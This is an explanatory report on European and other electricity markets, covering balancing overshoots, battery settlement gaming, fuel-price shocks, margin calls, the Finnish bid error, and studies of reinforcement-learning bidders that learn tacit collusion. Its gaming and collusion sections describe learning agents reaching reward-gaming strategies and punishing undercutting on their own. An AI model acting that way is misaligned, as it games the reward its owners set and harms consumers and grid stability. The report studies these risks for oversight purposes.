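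*Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025) simulated how multiple firms would respond to historical imbalances in Germany, varying their behaviour and the data they received. Implicit balancing substantially reduced the amount and cost of the reserves used, but it made the grid's frequency more variable, so lower balancing costs are poor evidence of a more stable grid. With some kinds of data and firms, it also narrowed the margin that protects the grid from a frequency collapse.

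### Gaming the quarter-hour

So far the batteries have caused overshoots by accident, but the settlement rules can also reward a firm for deliberately using its battery to worsen an imbalance. The price for a quarter-hour can depend on a few minutes in which the grid operator had to use its most expensive reserves, while the firm's payment depends on its total energy over all 15 minutes. The firm can therefore worsen the imbalance during the minutes that set the price and make up the energy during the rest.

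Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms*, looked for such opportunities in Belgian and Dutch data from 2023. They fixed the total energy for the quarter-hour from a battery with 10 MW of power and 20 MWh of storage, then used an optimiser to set its output for each minute.

One example comes from the evening of 25 March 2023, when Belgium had a small surplus. A battery that charged steadily at 2.6 MW would have helped, and would have been paid for it, since the price was −€84.75 per MWh. The optimiser also charged in almost every minute. In the seventh, when Elia was already using the most downward reserve, it discharged at full power instead. That made the surplus worse and forced Elia to use more extreme offers, which drove the price for the whole quarter-hour to −€351.26. The battery took 0.65 MWh from the grid in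 total, so the trick was worth about €173. (The paper gives €692.90, which matches 2.6 MW over a full hour.)

Another example relies on manual reserves, which stay active until the end of the quarter-hour once Elia calls on them. On the morning of 2 May 2023, Belgium had a surplus of 4.37 MW. Charging steadily at 8.9 MW would have turned it into a shortage, and the battery would have lost €304.60. The optimiser instead discharged the battery in the first minute, which made the surplus large enough to trigger manual reserves. With those reserves reducing the surplus, the battery could charge at an average of 8.9 MW without reversing the imbalance, and earned €195.30.

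The optimiser knew every minute's imbalance and every reserve offer in advance, which no real trader does. The examples therefore show that the rules allow this strategy, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used it. A learning agent rewarded only for settlement profit might still find a weaker version through trial and error, without anyone designing it. Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling every five minutes, so that a minute in the wrong direction costs more, or counting the minutes in which a firm helped.

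Firms can also profit by leaving a shortage in place. On several days in June 2019, Germany ran so short of power that its grid operators exhausted their reserves and needed help from abroad. Suspicion fell on traders who had left their positions short because they expected the imbalance price to be lower than the intraday price. If power costs €200 per MWh on the intraday market and the imbalance price turns out to be €120, a trader saves €8,000 by leaving 100 MWh unbought. If enough traders do this, they use up reserves that the operator needs for real failures.

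Forecast errors probably contributed too, so the episode is weak evidence of how much damage deliberate positions can do. It also differed from the Dutch swings because German firms learn the final imbalance price more than a week after delivery, according to Tolstrup and colleagues. These traders would therefore have been betting on an expected price, and the incentive to do so is the same whether a person or a program places the trade.

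### Changing the signal

Operators can try to prevent overshoots by changing what they publish or how they calculate the price. (Random delays built into the devices would instead spread out the response to a given price.)

TenneT lengthened its publication delay to make firms less sure how a response would turn out, but the models suggest that this could make overshoot worse. In the two-firm game, firms that responded later in the quarter-hour overshot more often. In the agent-based study, the effects on frequency were worse when the data came with long delays or showed the imbalance only in broad ranges. With a longer delay, batteries also keep responding to a shortage for longer after it has ended.

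But a delay may put some firms off responding at all. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) report in *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* that after the Dutch change, quarter-hours with less favourable prices for firms that help balance the grid became much more common, and firms came to see implicit balancing as riskier. Fewer firms responding would reduce overshoots, but the grid would also lose useful help. Elia instead plans to publish price forecasts to guide the response. With a good forecast, firms would know that help is already on its way, but they can still herd if they all act on it.

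Elia doesn't want firms to respond to very small imbalances, so it keeps the price at a neutral level while the imbalance is within 25 MW of zero, a range called the deadband. Just outside the deadband, the price jumps. If the neutral price is €80 and reserves cost €200, a shortage of 24 MW gives a price of €80 and a shortage of 26 MW gives €200. Elia has proposed blending the two prices gradually. With the formula that Bruninx and colleagues tested, the same shortages would give prices of €149 and €163.

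In the Belgian simulation, smoothing the price made little difference to the cost. An on-off battery still switches to full power when the price reaches its threshold, however gradually the price changes.

Under the current Belgian formula, a small amount of expensive manual reserve can set the price for everyone. Suppose Elia uses 90 MW of automatic reserve at €100 and 10 MW of manual reserve at €500. The price is then €500. A volume-weighted price would be €140, and fewer batteries would respond.

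Weighted prices help only when there are too many batteries. In the simulation, they gave the lowest costs for fleets of 300 MW or more, but the other two formulas were cheaper for smaller fleets because they drew more useful help from the batteries. Costs followed a similar curve under all three formulas, and Bruninx and colleagues conclude that reducing the swings within the quarter-hour matters more than the choice of formula. They suggest requiring batteries to respond along a set path, or fining those that contribute to large overshoots.

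Under the Dutch rules described in TenneT's *Balance delta*, TenneT applies dual pricing if it activated both upward and downward reserves in a quarter-hour and the net amount neither rose nor fell steadily. Firms with a shortage then generally pay the higher price, and firms with a surplus receive the lower one. An overshoot that forces the reserves to reverse can therefore take away the profit of everyone who responded to the price signal.

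In the two-firm game with some randomness, this rule led to fewer overshoots than German pricing at every timing and speed tested. But the Netherlands already combined single and dual pricing in this way when its reserves began to swing by a gigawatt, so the rule didn't prevent the problem in practice. It can also penalise a firm that did help, and the optimiser in the gaming study got around it by keeping the battery idle in minutes when the imbalance was close to zero. Using separate prices all the time, roughly as Belgium did before 2012, would remove most of the incentive to respond.

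**Prices that depend on local congestion.** Nguyen and colleagues deal with a different kind of overshoot, in which many devices in the same place respond and overload a local line. Dutch grid operators recorded unexpected peak flows at several substations between mid-2023 and early 2024. The suspected causes were implicit balancing, forecast errors and reserves that TenneT had activated in local networks.

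Under the proposal, the local grid operator forecasts congestion two quarter-hours ahead and warns the firms affected. Firms in the congested area lose the reward for departures from schedule that would add to the overload, while firms elsewhere keep the usual single price. The researchers simulated fleets of electric cars on part of the Dutch grid. With a single price everywhere, simultaneous charging caused overloads in 344 quarter-hours a year. Dual pricing in the congested area cut this to 292, a drop of about 15%, and reduced the firms' profits by just under 2%.

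This costs the firms little, but 85% of the overloaded quarter-hours remained. Firms would also have to forecast and schedule each area separately, which could make their errors larger, and owners of identical batteries could earn different amounts depending on where they live. Outside the congested area, every battery would still respond to the same price at the same moment.

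## How fuel shortages, wrong orders and margin calls amplify prices

The Dutch and Belgian overshoots built up within minutes, but a fuel shortage can keep electricity prices high for months. Most of that effect does not depend on trading software, because the last plant accepted in an auction sets the price for everyone. Software, wrong orders and sudden demands for cash (margin calls) can then push prices further.

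### From the gas price to the power price

When a gas plant sets the price and its owner offers at marginal cost, the power price is roughly

p = F ÷ η + e × C

Here F is the price of gas, η is the plant's efficiency (the share of the gas's energy that becomes electricity), e is the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour of electricity, and C is the price of an emissions permit. ACER's *Key developments in European gas wholesale markets* (2026) assumes an efficiency of 50% when it estimates how much gas power stations burn. Such a plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per MWh. With gas at €30 per MWh and permits at €70 per tonne, the power price is

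€30 ÷ 0.5 + 0.4 × €70 = €60 + €28 = €88

If the price of gas triples to €90, the power price becomes €180 + €28 = €208. ACER puts average gas prices in the 2022–2023 crisis at three times their earlier level. Power rises by 136%, less than the 200% rise in gas, because the carbon cost stays the same. In euros, power rises by more than gas, because each €1 increase in the gas price adds €2 to the power price.

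Buyers pay the increase on all their power, including the part that doesn't come from gas. In the four-plant region from the first section, the gas plant supplies 200 of the 900 MWh when the wind is steady. Tripling the gas price raises the hour's bill from €79,200 to €187,200. Of the €108,000 increase, only €24,000 covers the gas plant's extra fuel costs. The other €84,000 goes to the owners of the wind farm and the coal plant, whose costs haven't changed. Buyers who fixed their price in a forward contract avoid the increase until the contract runs out.

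The more often gas plants are the last ones accepted, the more a gas shock raises the average electricity price. According to Oilfield Technology's *Europe's electricity prices are still tied to gas*, which summarises work by the think tank IEEFA, spikes in gas prices have led to sharp jumps in day-ahead electricity prices in Italy and Germany, where gas often sets the price. ACER's *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) finds that gas plants provide most of the flexibility in the EU's power system, so they tend to run when demand exceeds wind and solar output.

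### Why a small loss of supply moves the price so far

Suppose gas is back at its usual price, the wind is weak, and the same region needs 840 MW. The wind farm and the coal plant are producing all they can, and the gas plant has 10 MW to spare, when part of the coal plant fails.

| Coal output lost (MW) | Share of demand | Last plant accepted | Price (€/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Gas | 90 |
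| 10 | 1.2% | Gas | 90 |
| 20 | 2.4% | Oil | 250 |
| 220 | 26% | None left | Price cap |

The first 10 MW cost buyers nothing extra, and the next 10 MW nearly triple the price. Real markets have hundreds of plants and so a smoother curve. For small changes, a useful approximation is

price rise in % ≈ supply lost in % ÷ (s + d)

where s is the percentage by which other suppliers raise their output when the price goes up by 1%, and d is the percentage by which consumers cut their use. On an ordinary afternoon with s at 0.5 and d at 0.05, losing 2% of supply raises the price by about 4%. On a winter evening with nearly every plant already running, s might be 0.02 and d 0.03, and the same loss raises the price by about 40%.

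Gas behaves in much the same way. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a 77% rise in the European gas price, from €36 to €64, would reduce gas-fired generation by only 5%. So if only power stations could cut back, a shortage equal to 5% of the gas they use would raise the price by 77%. By the formula above, that rise would add €56 per MWh to the price of power from gas.

In the last row of the table, no plant's fuel bill explains the price. Scarcity pricing lets the price rise above the running cost of every plant when supply is nearly or completely exhausted. It pays for plants that run only a few hours a year, and gives large customers a reason to cut their use. In Europe such prices come from the offers themselves, up to a cap. Texas, at the time of its 2021 crisis, also added an amount by formula:

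adder = chance of a shortage × (value of lost load − energy price)

The value of lost load is an estimate of what a megawatt-hour is worth to customers who would otherwise be cut off. Texas set it at $9,000. If the plants' offers gave a price of $100 and the chance of a shortage was 10%, the adder was 10% of the $8,900 difference between that price and the value of lost load, or $890. A program calculated the adder every few minutes from the remaining reserves.

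### What bidding software could add

Battery software holds energy back when it forecasts a higher price later. When the four-plant region has 900 MW of demand and weak wind, batteries supplying 60 MW for an hour would make its oil plant unnecessary and cut the price from €250 to €90 per MWh. If the software holds all of that energy back because it forecasts a severe shortage an hour later, buyers pay €144,000 more for the current hour.

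Whether waiting does harm depends on whether the forecast is right. If the shortage arrives, the stored energy supplies 60 MW of customers who would otherwise have lost power, and the extra €144,000 was worth paying. If the wind picks up instead, buyers have paid extra for nothing, and the batteries' energy sells at €90. One owner's mistaken forecast matters little in a large market, but a mistake in a weather forecast that most owners use holds back most of the batteries at the same time.

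Buyers can make a similar mistake by purchasing early. Suppose ten retailers each plan to buy 1 GWh of gas a day for ten days. A forecast of rising prices leads their software to buy everything on the first day, so demand that day is 100 GWh instead of 10. The price jumps, and a forecasting model that gives weight to recent prices may then predict a further rise. The retailers buy no more gas in total than they had planned, so the price should fall back once they have finished. When a shortage really is coming, early buying is useful because it raises the price while consumers still have time to save gas and sellers still have time to send more cargoes.

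Neither effect requires AI. People hoarded fuel and bought early long before they had software to do it. The argument that automation adds risk rests on the systems' speed and their similarity to one another. A trader who doubts a forecast can wait an hour, but an optimiser acts on it at the next interval unless its settings account for the forecast's uncertainty.

Batteries reduce price swings when their owners' forecasts are reasonably good, because buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive narrows the gap between high and low prices. Using different forecasts also helps, since some owners then sell while others wait.

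### Risk limits that force a trade

Firms limit how much their traders can lose. A common limit uses value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in twenty. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, which energy prices do only loosely, then

value at risk = 1.645 × σ × p × Q

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily price change as a share of the price, p is the price and Q is the size of the position.

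Suppose a retailer has bought 500 GWh of electricity futures, which are standardised forward contracts traded on an exchange. The price is €100 per MWh, σ is 2%, and its value-at-risk limit is €2 million. Value at risk is 1.645 × 0.02 × €100 × 500,000 = €1.645 million, so the position is allowed. Then a gas shortage raises the price to €150 and σ to 4%. Value at risk rises to €4.94 million, although the retailer hasn't traded and has made a profit. The limit now allows a position of at most 203 GWh, so the retailer has to sell 297 GWh.

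Selling in a rising market pushes the futures price down, so this limit calms prices at first. The retailer still needs the 297 GWh for its customers and has to buy it again later. A generator that has sold 500 GWh of futures under the same limit has to buy 297 GWh back, which pushes the price up. Limits on buyers therefore amplify price falls, and limits on sellers amplify price rises. If the retailer and the generator trade on the same morning, they can trade with each other and the price need not move. But firms that have reached their limits can't take the other side of new trades, so the next order moves the price more.

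Another problem with the limit in the example is that it counts only the futures. The retailer bought them because it had promised its customers a fixed price, so selling them leaves it more exposed. A limit on the combined position of futures and customer contracts wouldn't force the sale. A risk manager might notice this and grant an exception, but software with a hard limit on the futures alone would sell within seconds.

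### A margin call on one terawatt-hour

Futures can also force a trade through margin calls. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a future and collects cash or other collateral to protect itself. Initial margin is a deposit against possible losses, and variation margin covers losses that have already occurred, usually day by day. A margin call is a demand for such cash while the position is still open.

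Suppose a generator sells 1 TWh of next year's output at €80 per MWh. When the futures price reaches €200, its contracts have lost 1,000,000 × €120 = €120 million, which it must pay in cash. The clearing house may also raise the deposit because prices have become more volatile. If the deposit rises from 15% to 30% of the contracts' value, it grows from €12 million to €60 million, and the generator has to find €168 million in all.

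Next year the generator can sell its output for €200 million, so after the €120 million loss on the futures it still keeps the €80 million it wanted. But it needs cash for the margin call now, before that revenue arrives. If banks won't lend it the money, it has to close its position by buying back 1 TWh. That order pushes the price up, and each further rise of €1 per MWh means every other generator that has sold 1 TWh must post another €1 million in margin. Some of them may then have to buy back too.

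A generator that has also bought its gas in advance is better protected, because when gas and power prices rise together, it receives margin on its gas contracts while paying margin on its power contracts. The two payments cancel directly only if the same clearing house handles both.

### Texas, February 2021

In mid-February 2021, extreme cold froze power stations and gas equipment across Texas just as heating demand rose. FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found in their joint November 2021 report that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days. At the worst point, the system operator, ERCOT, ordered grid companies to disconnect 20,000 MW of customer demand. Freezing and fuel problems caused about three quarters of the plant failures. The power cuts also created a physical feedback loop by hitting some gas producers, which then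 delivered less gas to the power stations.

The inquiry attributes the shortage to equipment and fuel problems, not trading. ERCOT's automated pricing program pushed prices down because it treated disconnected customers as if they no longer needed power. Some prices fell to around $1,200 per MWh while millions of people had no electricity. The state's utility commission considered this plainly wrong, and on 15 February it ordered ERCOT to hold prices at the $9,000 cap for as long as the cuts lasted.

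The cuts ended late on 17 February, but ERCOT kept the price at the cap until the morning of the 19th. The state's independent market monitor, Potomac Economics, put the cost of those extra hours at about $16 billion. The longest stretch of extreme prices therefore resulted from a decision by people, not an AI agent, to overrule a fixed formula that didn't account for forced cuts. A program that computes prices from false premises can still mislead everyone who responds to them. A bidding program at a Texan battery, for example, could not have detected that the $1,200 price was an error.

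### Europe's margin calls in 2022

The price of gas on the Dutch TTF hub, Europe's benchmark, reached €227 per MWh on 7 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, and €339 in late August, 18 times its level in early 2021. At the August price, a power plant running at 50% efficiency would need €678 of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity. *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Central Bank, attributes the surge mainly to the loss of Russian gas and says that heat and drought raised power prices further by reducing nuclear and hydro output. Producers couldn't replace the lost fuel quickly.

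The margin calls were very large. Initial margin requirements about doubled between late 2021 and mid-2022, and variation margin followed the price swings. Firms used up cash reserves and borrowed. From March to April 2022, the credit lines that banks offered to power producers roughly doubled, to over €6 billion. The German government guaranteed credit for firms that couldn't otherwise meet their margin calls.

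Some firms also reduced their need for cash by moving contracts. In a liquidity swap, a bank takes over the client's futures and replaces them with a private contract. The bank pays the clearing house, while the client pays a fee and owes variation margin only above a threshold. The bank now carries the risk that the client will fail. Banks were already a bottleneck, as four of them handled about 85% of the positions in exchange-traded energy commodities.

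Furtuna and colleagues simulated further price rises and found that electricity producers, unlike the generator short of cash in the example, would on average have gained on their power derivatives. Power distributors were the most exposed, with about one in three facing a cash drain. The researchers warn that they couldn't see the firms' physical positions, so a gain elsewhere may have offset a loss on derivatives.

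It is harder to establish whether the margin calls pushed prices up further. *Clearing Commodity Markets and Financial Stability*, by the exchanges' industry body, the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that some banks stopped extending credit to smaller or weaker commodity traders and that participants cut back their trading. But *The August 2022 surge in the price of natural gas futures* (2023), a study by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, found no sign that firms had reduced their TTF positions, which were slightly larger than before. Firms also met their margin calls on time. ESMA's announcement of the study (2023) added that trading had not dried up as much as the record prices might suggest.

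Both accounts can be true, because stronger firms may have taken over weaker firms' positions. Still, a wave of forced buybacks should have shrunk total positions, and in the main gas contract they didn't shrink. ESMA's data cover gas, so German power futures could have behaved differently. The safest reading is that margin calls severely strained energy firms and put pressure on governments to rescue them, but haven't been shown to have pushed prices up further.

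Clearing houses calculate margin with fixed models, a form of rule-based automation. In 2022 those models worked as designed, raising the amount of cash firms had to post as prices and volatility rose, and so passed the price shock on to firms' cash balances. Furtuna and colleagues attribute the price surge itself to war, weather and a lack of spare supply, none of which requires trading software.

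### The order that turned Finnish prices negative

On 23 November 2023, the energy firm Kinect Energy offered to sell power it didn't have in Finland, an average of 5,787 MW for every hour of the next day, at the lowest price the auction allowed. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023) put Finland's consumption at the time at about 11,000 MW, so the offer equalled about half of it. Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) reported that the day-ahead price fell to −€500 per MWh for ten hours and averaged −€203.40 over the day. The Nordic average was €35.28.

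Kinect had meant to buy electricity. It told the Finnish regulator that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, the news outlet MTV Uutiset reported. The usual trader was away, and the substitute sent the bid without knowing about the error. Kinect's description of how the error arose is blacked out in the published version of its account. An industry official wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

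The low price threatened the physical supply. A real power station would have had to pay €500 for each megawatt-hour it delivered, so its owner had good reason to shut it down, and the nonexistent wind power could not have replaced it. The Finnish delegation described this fear in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). The grid operator, Fingrid, asked firms to offer their plants again in the intraday market. It also asked consumers, in *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023), to ignore the cheap hours and use electricity as they would on any other Friday.

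Negative prices still encouraged Finns to use more electricity, and consumption that Friday rose to its highest level of the year so far, MTV Uutiset reports. It is unknown how much of the increase came from people and how much from heaters and car chargers that switch on automatically in cheap hours. An appeal from the grid operator has no effect on a device that follows the day-ahead price unless somebody overrides the device.

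The generators kept their plants ready, and Kinect began buying on Thursday evening to cover what it had sold. Intraday offers stayed at about €70–80, although sellers could have asked for nearly €10,000. The Finnish delegation credits the sellers with not taking unfair advantage. Competition may partly explain the low offers, but an autobidder set only to maximise profit would have no reason to offer less than the highest price it could get from a buyer that had to buy.

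Delivering 5,787 MW for 24 hours at an average price of −€203.40 per MWh would have cost Kinect about €28 million, and buying the same energy at €75 per MWh would have cost another €10 million. The press reported a loss of about €50 million, which suggests that Kinect paid more than €75 for some of the power or owed other charges as well.

No one has presented evidence that an AI agent or an autobidder wrote the order. Fixed-rule automation did contribute to what followed, because the auction's algorithm accepted an implausible order and calculated prices from it as usual. In NVE-RME's *Request for information* (2023), the Nordic regulators noted that the exchange, Nord Pool, already had a reasonability check that compared orders with those of earlier days, and asked whether it had spotted the order before passing it on. The Finnish delegation complained that the exchanges neither reacted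 during bidding nor corrected the obvious mistake afterwards. The Norwegian regulator nevertheless concluded in NVE-RME's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) that Nord Pool had not breached its obligations as an exchange. A separate Finnish investigation under market-abuse law was still open at the time.

A simple limit would probably have caught the order. Nord Pool's *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), written with about twenty trading firms, gives the example of a trader who offers 200 MW from a 20 MW plant. It recommends a tool that flags any volume above the plant's capacity, and a second person to check the final bid. Nord Pool's own check only flags unusual orders, and its staff may then phone the firm. If nobody answers before the deadline, the auction may run with the order unchanged.

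Automation would remove some of these errors and add others. Software that copies the forecast straight into the bid can't mistype it or pick the wrong day. But a wrong unit in its code would affect every bid until someone noticed, and a program that trades every few minutes can send many wrong orders before then. Nord Pool also describes a system fault that lets only some of a firm's orders through, so that the firm sells less than it meant to. A check for unusually large volumes would not catch this.

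### The gas shock of 2026

The next large shock to European gas prices came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Tankers stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20% of the world's exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG). The TTF price rose about 70% within a week, according to ACER. The EU had received only 4% of its winter gas imports from Qatar, the main exporter affected, but it now had to compete with Asian buyers for the remaining cargoes. Its gas stores were also close to their lowest level in nine years.

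ACER attributes the price surge to this loss of supply, uncertainty about how long it would last, and low stocks. It doesn't name automated trading as a cause. ACER's *Analysis of the European LNG market developments* links renewed volatility to geopolitical tension and the closure of the strait.

This is only weak evidence that automated trading played no role. European trade reports don't yet identify algorithms, so ACER couldn't easily have measured the share of automated trades even if it had tried. Because the supply curve is steep, the shortage alone can account for a large rise. But cargoes already at sea were still arriving in the first week, so much of that week's increase reflected expectations, which similar forecasts and early buying could amplify the most. Nobody has yet separated the effect of such trading from that of the shortage.

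### How far the Bank of England's warning applies

The warning that AI agents could amplify a market shock comes mainly from finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argues in *Agents of change* (speech, 30 June 2026) that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could make markets more volatile under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She says that for now trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so her argument is about what could happen if that changes. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. In April she told a parliamentary committee that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

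The argument that common triggers lead to similar behaviour applies to power at least as well as to shares. Battery owners in one price zone follow the same imbalance price and often the same weather forecasts. The Dutch reserve swings are evidence of what a joint response can do, whether or not AI was involved.

The argument that a selloff can feed on itself works for electricity futures but less well for physical power. A firm that trades futures has margin calls and risk limits much like those of a hedge fund, and its forced trades can trigger others. A battery can sell only what it has stored, and its sales during a shortage bring the price down. Day-ahead prices are also tied to plants' running costs, at least until supply runs out. Power is more dangerous than shares in one respect, because a false price can shut down a power station, a risk that caused concern in Finland in 2023.

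The objectives of learning agents and language models can drift, but there is little public evidence that either submits live bids in electricity markets. An optimiser keeps the objective its owner gave it, usually to maximise the owner's profit, and this can conflict with the needs of the grid even without drift.

Breeden also asks whether authorities could observe and contain the agents' behaviour, and suggests markets might need a kill switch to stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. Agents' behaviour is also hard to observe in electricity markets, and it is harder to contain than in finance because customers keep using electricity when trading stops.

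## How bidding algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement

The price shocks of 2021, 2022 and 2026 all began with a loss of supply. Prices can also stay high when there is plenty of capacity, if its owners bid far above their costs. A learning agent could discover by trial and error that high bids are profitable, without anyone telling it to bid high. Owners who use the same bidding software might get a similar result without any learning.

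### Three causes of a high price

Suppose two generators, A and B, can each supply 100 MW at a cost of €20 per MWh, and customers buy the same amount at any price.

If customers need 210 MW, the two plants can't meet demand, and this scarcity raises the price to the cap even if both owners offer their power at cost.

If customers need 150 MW, there is enough capacity to supply them, but A can provide only 100 MW. B can ask for €200 and still sell the other 50 MW, for a profit of 50 × €180 = €9,000. B has market power and doesn't need A's cooperation. A has no reason to interfere, because it sells all its output at €200 too.

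If customers need only 100 MW, either plant can serve them alone. When B asks for €200, A can offer €199 and take the whole sale, so competition should push the price towards €20. If the price stays at €60 because each owner expects the other to retaliate against a price cut, the owners are tacitly colluding, which means they keep the price high without any agreement.

An ordinary cartel relies on an agreement. In Colombia, some generating firms cut their prices together after the government announced a reform to prevent coordination but before it took effect. Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues conclude in *Anticipatory Responses and Coordinated Bidding in the Colombian Wholesale Energy Market* that the firms' coordination probably required explicit communication.

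### Punishment and forgiveness

Tacit collusion works only if something stops each owner from undercutting the other. In the table, customers need 100 MW in every round, and the auction splits the sale equally between the owners when their offers match.

| Round | A's offer (€/MWh) | B's offer (€/MWh) | A's profit (€) | B's profit (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 60 | 3,500 | 0 |
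| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

A undercuts B in round 2 and earns an extra €1,500. B then offers power at cost for two rounds (the punishment), and A can do no better than match it. Both then go back to €60 (the forgiveness). Over rounds 2 to 4, A earns €3,500 instead of the €6,000 it would have earned by leaving its offer unchanged.

Whether the threat works depends on how much A cares about later rounds. If a euro in the next round is worth δ euros to A now, undercutting doesn't pay when

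2,000 × δ + 2,000 × δ² > 1,500

This holds for any δ above 0.5. δ is practically 1 for an owner who bids every five minutes, while a learning agent's δ is its discount factor, which the designer chooses.

B also has to detect the price cut. In this example, the price drops to €55 and B sells nothing. On a real grid, the price might have dropped because the wind picked up, so B could punish A for a cut it didn't make or mistake a real cut for the effect of wind.

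### Learned collusion and collusion by mistake

Much of the current concern goes back to *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market with few sellers where Q-learning programs set the prices. Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward from each action in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate, had no instructions to collude and started with no information about the market.

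Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, cite later experiments with mixed results. When sellers took turns setting prices, some programs settled on a collusive price and others went through cycles of high prices. In some markets with few sellers, programs colluded more than people did.

High prices in a simulation can also come from poor learning. Suppose A's program tries €55 once, when B's program happens to try €50. A sells nothing, and its program records €55 as a bad offer. If both programs then stop experimenting, they may stay at €60 indefinitely, although neither would punish a price cut. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov address this kind of outcome in *Collusion by mistake* (2024) and ask in the subtitle whether sophisticated algorithms really drive the extra profits. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) cites an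 earlier paper by Abada and Lambin as finding that independent learning programs running storage could make "seemingly collusive" decisions.

A competitor with a better program would bring down a high price that results from the other programs' mistakes, but if those programs had learned to punish undercutting, they would retaliate. One way to tell which is happening is to force one agent to undercut and watch how the others respond.

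### Four generators on a small grid

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran this test on a simulated grid of seven points joined by power lines. Four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW served a fixed demand of 66, 85 or 96 MW. Any three of them could meet the highest demand, so no generator was indispensable unless a full line cut off its rivals. They adapted the grid from an earlier study, which had designed it so that strong collusion could arise.

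They combined the three levels of demand with three sets of generating costs, from identical to very different, and ran each combination with and without limits on the lines, for a total of 18 environments.

In every round, each agent chose one number, β, which set how steeply its offers rose above its cost:

offer = marginal cost + β × share of capacity in use

For example, with a cost of €20 and a β of 100, an agent's offer price at half its capacity was €70. The agent then received its own output and profit and the price at every point on the grid, but not its rivals' offers. The agents trained for 100,000 rounds in each environment, experimenting less and less, and the researchers measured prices over the last 10,000 rounds.

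Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. This suggests that much of the increase came from market power, because rivals can't send more power over a full line to compete with a generator on the other side.

The researchers picked three of the nine environments with line limits for closer tests, two with low demand and one with medium demand. They looked for stable bidding below the highest allowed offer and for agents that were passing up a short-term gain.

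The researchers forced one agent to undercut its rivals by switching it to whatever offer would earn it the most in the current round. In both low-demand cases, the rivals cut their offers, the undercutting agent's profit fell, and the rivals then moved back towards their old offers. In one of these cases, only two of the three rivals punished the undercutting, while the third hardly reacted. In the medium-demand case, no rival punished the undercutting agent, and it kept its gain.

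The researchers also retrained the agents with little memory and almost no concern for future profit. They expected this to lower prices if the agents had been colluding, but offers didn't fall consistently in any of the three cases. In the two low-demand cases, the agents no longer punished price cuts, which the researchers count as evidence of collusion. This evidence is weak, because an agent that can't remember a price cut can't punish it.

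Each generator in turn switched from its learned offer to the offer that would earn it the most immediately, given the others' offers. In the low-demand cases, the first generator to switch initially earned more, but as competition returned, profits fell below the level the learning agents had sustained. The medium-demand case didn't show this pattern.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the two low-demand cases are consistent with tacit collusion, supported by market power from the full lines, and that the medium-demand case reflects ordinary market power. The forced-undercutting test is the most convincing evidence. But market power can't fully explain the medium-demand case, because a well-trained agent would have taken the gain that the undercutting agent kept. Imperfect learning probably also contributed.

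The experiment differs greatly from a live market. Demand, costs and the grid stayed the same in every round, which made a price cut easy to recognise. At one auction every five minutes, 100,000 rounds would take about 347 days, and no grid goes that long without changes in weather or demand.

The agents also didn't learn as independently as separate firms would. Each agent had an "actor", which chose the offers, and a "critic", which estimated how profitable they would be. During training, the critics could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would normally keep from one another. After training, the agents bid without this information, but it had already shaped what they learned. The study is therefore good evidence that learned punishment is possible in an electricity auction, but weak evidence that separate firms' agents would learn it by themselves. The researchers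 call their results an "alarm bell" rather than conclusive evidence.

### When competitors share software

Firms that buy bidding software from the same supplier act less independently, since one program writes offers for all of them. American tenants and other plaintiffs have raised a similar issue about housing, alleging in lawsuits that landlords and the software companies RealPage and Yardi had illegal agreements to restrain competition (Harrington, 2024). Harrington also cites a study of German petrol stations, many of which had adopted one company's pricing software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them used pricing algorithms.

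Eschenbaum, an economist at the consultancy Swiss Economics, looked for such an effect among 52 large Australian batteries between April 2025 and February 2026. He had their offers for every five-minute interval and used public sources to identify the software that wrote them for 42 of the batteries. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two thirds of the capacity of those 42.

In July 2025, the Australian market operator also began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with each battery's level on the previous day. Afterwards, offers from batteries in the same region with the same software changed at more similar times, with the average correlation in timing rising from 0.22 to 0.35. For batteries in the same region with different software, the correlation stayed close to zero.

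Batteries with the same forecast have good reason to act alike, so this isn't evidence of collusion. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether owners were giving up profit in a way that helped their competitors. He took evening intervals when a battery was offering energy slightly above the market price, lowered the price of part of that energy so it would sell, and recalculated the whole market with a replica of the dispatch engine. The profit calculation allowed for what the energy could have earned later.

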